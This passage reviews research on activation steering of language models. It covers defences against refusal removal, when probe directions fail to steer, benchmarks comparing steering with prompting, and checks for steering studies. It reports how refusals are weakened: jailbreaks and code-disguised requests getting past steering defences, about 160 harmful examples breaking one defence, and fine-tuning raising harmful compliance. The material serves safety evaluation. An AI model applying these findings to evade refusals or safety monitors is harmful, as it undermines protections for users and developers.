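where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. With averages of 6 and 2 and variances of 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 4, d falls to 0.125, and the difference of means says little about which requests are harmful. Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's original refusals and ordinary answers, so the model has to distinguish the requests in some other way.

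Brugere and colleagues compared the method with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, under five attacks. The method had the best average on a score that combined resistance to attack with the quality of the answers. The score included quality because a harm classifier can rate a damaged model as safe when it answers harmful requests with gibberish. They did not test attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples. A detector that relies on the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests would probably work less well on the defended model, a side effect that the paper's tests of behaviour would not show.

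Extra training can weaken refusals even without steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that after Qwen 2.5 32B was trained to notice when it was being steered, it complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. It also complied more often than the original model at every steering strength tested. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning probably undid part of the safety training, even though the training data included ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

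### Open-weight models and services that offer steering

Only someone who runs a model can change its activations directly. When a company offers a model through a website or programming interface, normally only the company can do this, and users can influence the activations only through what they type. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it.

Conditional steering and AlphaSteer are extra steps that run alongside the model. They can protect a hosted model from jailbreak prompts, but someone running their own copy can leave them out. Changes made by training stay in the weights, though a determined user can train them away. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to break HARC, which they present as a defence for models whose weights attackers can't reach. Defences such as INSEP are designed to resist people who have the weights, but can only make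 one kind of tampering harder. Developers can't add filters, monitor use or withdraw access after releasing the weights, so before release they have to consider what the model could do without its refusals.

A company that lets customers steer a hosted model keeps the weights but gives up some control of the activations. The audit suggests that the company can't judge a vector by its label and should test each one on harmful requests, with and without jailbreak wording, at every strength it allows. Checking the vector's overlap with the refusal direction is a quick first screen, but it would miss vectors that weaken refusals in other ways. Offering a fixed set of vectors, cleaned by a method like Li and Kasneci's, is safer than accepting arbitrary ones. Separate classifiers on requests and answers remain useful in either case, because steering the model doesn't change the classifiers' activations.

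## When a direction detects a concept but does not control it

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, steering along a probe's direction often failed to control the concept that the probe detected in the model's activations, for four main reasons.

A direction may detect information that the model does not use. Suppose one number in an activation records the topic of a question, but no later layer uses that number. A probe could read the topic from it perfectly, but changing the number would not affect the output.

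The direction may track something that is only correlated with the concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that directions for correctness, safety or bias in question answering reflect statistics of the model's own answers, such as how strongly it favours one of them. If a model is usually more confident in its correct answers, a "correctness" probe could score well by detecting confidence. Steering along the probe's direction might then make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

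Steering with a direction that detects a concept may fail because later layers undo the change, or because several layers do the same job and changing one has little effect. The model may also lack the needed ability, since a model can recognise a request for Arabic without being able to write it. A failed steering experiment doesn't show which of these explanations applies, and more than one may.

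### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that a lack of ability can't explain. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 medical questions ten times. If at least six answers to a question were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question but had reasoned to a wrong answer. Overthinking errors made up 31% of all wrong answers.

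A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the activations encode the difference, because always guessing "other" would be 66.7% accurate, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors. A second probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu computed the steering direction by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones. Other versions used the probe's weights, several layers, several directions at once, or activations from the end of the question. Liu tried 29 configurations in total on 1,273 test questions. The table compares some of the results with two other approaches.

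| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the detected kind of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vector shared by all kinds of error | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Small trained nonlinear network | +2.8 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 |

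The steering was strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely, but it often broke more answers than it corrected. The code also worked, since a refusal vector added in the same way increased refusals. A single configuration can't rule out a small gain (the 95% interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4), so the conclusion depends on all 29 configurations together.

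Liu argues that the error directions overlap heavily with the general difference between correct and wrong answers, so moving along them disturbs computation the model needs. Liu contrasts them with the refusal direction, which hardly overlaps with that difference and can be steered. But almost any direction unrelated to medical errors, even a random one, would have little overlap, so this comparison doesn't explain why refusal steering works.

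Timing may matter as much. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. A probe that read the end of the question, before the model began to answer, was only 54.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The signal therefore develops during the reasoning, and a vector taken from finished answers may describe a mistake the model has already made.

Such a signal can still help a model decide when not to answer. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUC on the test questions was 0.61, compared with 0.57 for the best of five simple uncertainty measures. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUC of 0.635, but this prompt change lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

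Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern with factual questions. Steering three models towards "I don't know" raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on errors where the model's answers varied across attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it repeated consistently. On questions that a model had answered wrongly at first but correctly in at least one other attempt, steering produced the correct answer 3 to 11% of the time, about as often as random directions did (6 to 9%).

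### A direction for minus signs

Steering can also have a strong effect without controlling the intended concept. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. For example, a single wrong sign led Qwen 2.5 72B to give the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83.

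They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured, at every layer, the sign's lead (the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign). In 70 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a direction for "minus" at a few late layers. The table gives the results for determinants at the highest strength, covering minus signs in wrong and correct solutions and plus signs in correct ones.

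| Model | Errors with a late peak | Minus changed, wrong solutions | Minus changed, correct solutions | Plus changed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Random directions of the same size changed at most 1 of 923 minus signs, so in four of the models the direction clearly affects the sign. But the direction represents minus signs rather than mistakes. In Llama, it changed 95% of the minus signs in correct solutions and only 35% of those in wrong ones. A researcher who tested it only on wrong solutions would think it repaired errors.

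Phi-4 had the most consistent location and the least response to steering. The sign it wrote had a median lead of 17.8 logits over the other sign, which made it about 50 million times as likely. About 15 layers contributed to this lead, and disabling the fifteen that contributed most lowered it by only 1.34 logits. Other models also had backups, so removing the direction from any one layer usually did almost nothing. But removing it from five layers together lowered Llama's lead by 4.25 logits on new determinant problems.

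The size of Phi-4's lead and the number of layers behind it explain its resistance to steering better than the type of layer does. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering works better on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign the model already favours. But in their own results, steering changed 13 of 14 minus signs in Llama's new integration errors, the highest share of any model, even though Llama's main sign layer is an amplifier. The experiments scored only the next sign. At high strengths the models often failed to finish a solution with a readable answer, so it is unclear how many corrected signs would have led to correct solutions.

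### Steering towards a language

Researchers couldn't steer Llama 3 8B Instruct into Arabic, seemingly because it wrote Arabic poorly even when asked. They repeated the test on a version fine-tuned for Arabic. When asked for a recipe in Arabic, this version wrote one, though it began to repeat itself. Steering could make it answer in English instead, but steering it from English into Arabic produced broken, repeated fragments. Since the model wrote better Arabic when asked than when steered, lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

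*CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides a broader test, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. It combines the share of answers in the target language (F) with their relevance to the question (R):

score = 2FR / (F + R)

An answer set that is always in the right language but only half relevant scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each steering method uses its best settings, and the instruction is a short request in English, such as "Respond in German".

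| Method | Average of 32 languages | Arabic | Georgian | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 88.8 | 32.9 | 8.5 |
| Instruction | 67.7 | 62.9 | 80.3 | 33.5 |
| Linear probe's weights | 48.6 | 14.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| LDA | 23.6 | 34.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, yet their weights made much worse steering vectors than the difference of means. LDA did even worse. The Arabic scores also suggest that the direction contributed to the earlier failure, although Llama 3.1 is a newer model. In Tibetan, both the instruction and steering did badly, as one would expect if the model barely knows the language. In Georgian, the instruction worked well but steering didn't.

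The comparison is uneven because the difference of means used 10 million tokens per language, while the probe and LDA used about 100,000 examples or tokens per group. A shortage of data hurts LDA more because it has to estimate how every pair of activation values varies together.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions more fairly by using the same data for all of them and allowing each the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective, and some directions between them were better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The in-between directions lost some or all of their advantage when the texts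 for the probe matched those for steering. A probe's direction can therefore steer well, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it will.

### Whether safety interventions find harmfulness

Harmfulness is the most important concept for safety. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an intervention that had found this concept should also work on harmful requests with unfamiliar wording and leave other abilities intact. They tested two methods that learn changes to activations from examples, ReFT and LoFiT, and two that need no such training, conditional steering and affine concept editing. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, counting an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse.

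| Method | Attack success, plain harmful requests | Attack success, six jailbreaks | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 6.0% | 44.3% | 55.2% |
| LoFiT | 2.5% | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Conditional steering | 2.0% | 40.5% | 54.5% |
| Affine concept editing | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| LoFiT with reasoning about harm | 0.0% | 10.4% | 56.5% |

The first three methods nearly always blocked plain requests but failed to block more than 40% of jailbreaks. Affine concept editing resisted most jailbreaks but destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. Yang and colleagues plausibly conclude that such methods don't reliably find the concept, but some failures may have another cause. Requests disguised as code succeeded 77 to 83% of the time against the first three methods, and Chua and colleagues found that such requests suppressed the harmfulness signal in Llama 3.1 8B. If the same happened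 in these tests, even a perfect direction for harmfulness would have done little, because the model wouldn't have detected that the requests were harmful.

They also present a theorem to explain the failures, which is that removing all information about a concept from the activations always distorts them at least as much as replacing every activation with the average. The theorem can't be true in this general form. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with equally many of each, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. Setting the first number to 0.5 removes all information about harm and keeps the second number. The average squared change is 0.25, compared with 1.25 for replacing both numbers with their averages. Removing the information about harm damages other useful information only when the two are mixed together. This may often be the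 case in language models, but it has to be tested by experiment.

To fix this, they trained the model to name the harmful concept in a request before answering. With this training data, LoFiT's average failure rate on jailbreaks fell from 44.9% to 10.4%, without reducing its mathematics performance. The gain came from changing how the model processes requests, so it isn't evidence that steering the original model can find the concept.

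### Reliability across prompts

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used contrastive activation addition to steer Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and traits. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

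In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, partly because of the answer format. The team had balanced how often "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour, but vectors still moved the models more easily towards one letter, and that letter varied between datasets.

When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, most vectors that had worked before still worked, though usually less well. Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a problem because people most want to steer a model when it doesn't already behave as they wish.

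The results are also mixed when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that those computed from prompts asking for a style often lost much of their effect when the model summarised texts or wrote emails. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors that carried over between several datasets in Gemma 3 12B but had no effect in Qwen 3.5 9B. The similarity between vectors didn't predict whether they would carry over. Vectors from different datasets were moderately similar in Qwen, where none worked, while one Gemma vector carried over despite pointing in a different direction from the rest.

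### Steering against a simple prompt

There is little reason to steer a model if a sentence in the prompt works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer full of the concept would score 0 if it ignored the instruction. The researchers chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

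In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but well behind at steering. In CLaS-Bench, difference of means beat prompting, possibly because the task and data were different. CLaS-Bench steered the output language, which is a property of the whole text, and its vectors used millions of tokens per language. AxBench used 144 examples for each concept, and many of its concepts were much narrower.

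How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
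| Characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak attribute the difference to knowledge, since acting like Marie Curie requires facts about her that a prompt can elicit and a single vector may not. Steering also lowered the average relevance of the answers from 79 or more to 44, and their coherence from about 88 to 49. These averages cover all trials, probably including steering strengths too high for practical use, so they may exaggerate how much well-tuned steering degrades answers.

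### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They start from the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concept directions must overlap.

Under one hypothesis, each prompt has an axis that runs from the current activation to one that would produce a fluent answer with the concept. A steering vector has one part along this axis and a sideways part at a right angle to it. Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0) and two vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the axis, but their sideways parts are opposite. One sideways part may strengthen the target concept while the other strengthens competing concepts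 and delays it. The sideways directions that strengthen the target concept form "sensitive sectors" around the axis, and the axis and sectors together suggest a cylinder.

The size of the sideways part is easy to calculate, but its effect depends on which concepts make up the axis for that prompt, and the axis alone doesn't determine which ones they are. For example, with three concepts at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept or a mixture of the first two. The team concludes that researchers can predict overall trends but not reliably the result for a single prompt.

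The experiments tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of each vector meant the concept needed stronger steering to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths, as the hypothesis predicts. Prompts with similar axes didn't respond to steering at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

The second result is weaker support, because many other explanations, including nonlinear layers and noisy measurements, could also account for the lack of correlation. The proof of unpredictability rules out only prediction from the axis and the steering vector alone. The sensitivity also uses the gradient of the output for each prompt, and it does predict the effect of small steps.

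### When steering is dependable

Defenders of steering argue that many of its failures come from crude methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and compares its effect on activations with that of ordinary vectors. A prompt changes the activations of different tokens by different amounts, whereas common methods shift them all equally. A method that estimates the strength for each token beat earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench. Prompting remained better at complex instructions, which a single direction could not represent.

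Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar case for sparse autoencoders, which did poorly in AxBench. Choosing and labelling the features with supervision brought their performance close to that of fine-tuning. But this supervision requires labelled examples, and much of the appeal of autoencoders is that they find features without them.

The quality of the contrast set also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors work more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the same average, (1, 0), as the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The first two each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average, and the second two only 0.45. The average alone does not show this difference in consistency.

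The same paper, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, reports that clear separation between the two groups of activations also predicts success. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). They describe their measure both as a difference between activations and as a difference between trait scores, so it may not measure separation in the same sense. Comparing such different behaviours may also hide a pattern among vectors for similar ones.

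Across these results, steering is fairly dependable for broad behaviours the model already shows, such as refusing, writing in a familiar language or expressing a personality trait. It is much less dependable for facts, multi-step reasoning and narrow instructions. The vector should come from consistent examples and from prompts like those it will be used on, and its strength should be moderate.

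### Checks for a steering study

A comparison with random directions shows whether the chosen direction matters or any disturbance would do. Giving the random directions the same length may not be enough, because some directions disturb the output more than others. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched the side effect, which they measured on neutral sentences as

K = average of Σ p₀(t) ln(p₀(t) / p₁(t))

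Here p₀(t) and p₁(t) are the probabilities of next token t without and with steering. If steering changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, K is 0.19. If it leaves them unchanged, K is 0.

Researchers should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another that includes new wording, new tasks and cases the model already got right. The sign study tested such cases and found that steering with its direction also made correct answers wrong. Reporting the share of inputs that steering moved the wrong way is as important as reporting the average, because Tan and colleagues found many such inputs.

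K measures only the change in the next token after neutral text, so researchers also need to test the model's other abilities and read some of its steered answers. For example, affine concept editing looked like the best of the untrained safety methods until Yang and colleagues tested the edited model on mathematics.

Finally, a study should compare steering with a good prompt and tune both with equal effort. A single short instruction is too weak a baseline if the researchers tried dozens of layers and strengths for the vector. They can write several prompts, choose the best on the same validation examples they use to tune steering, and compare it with the tuned vector on new examples.
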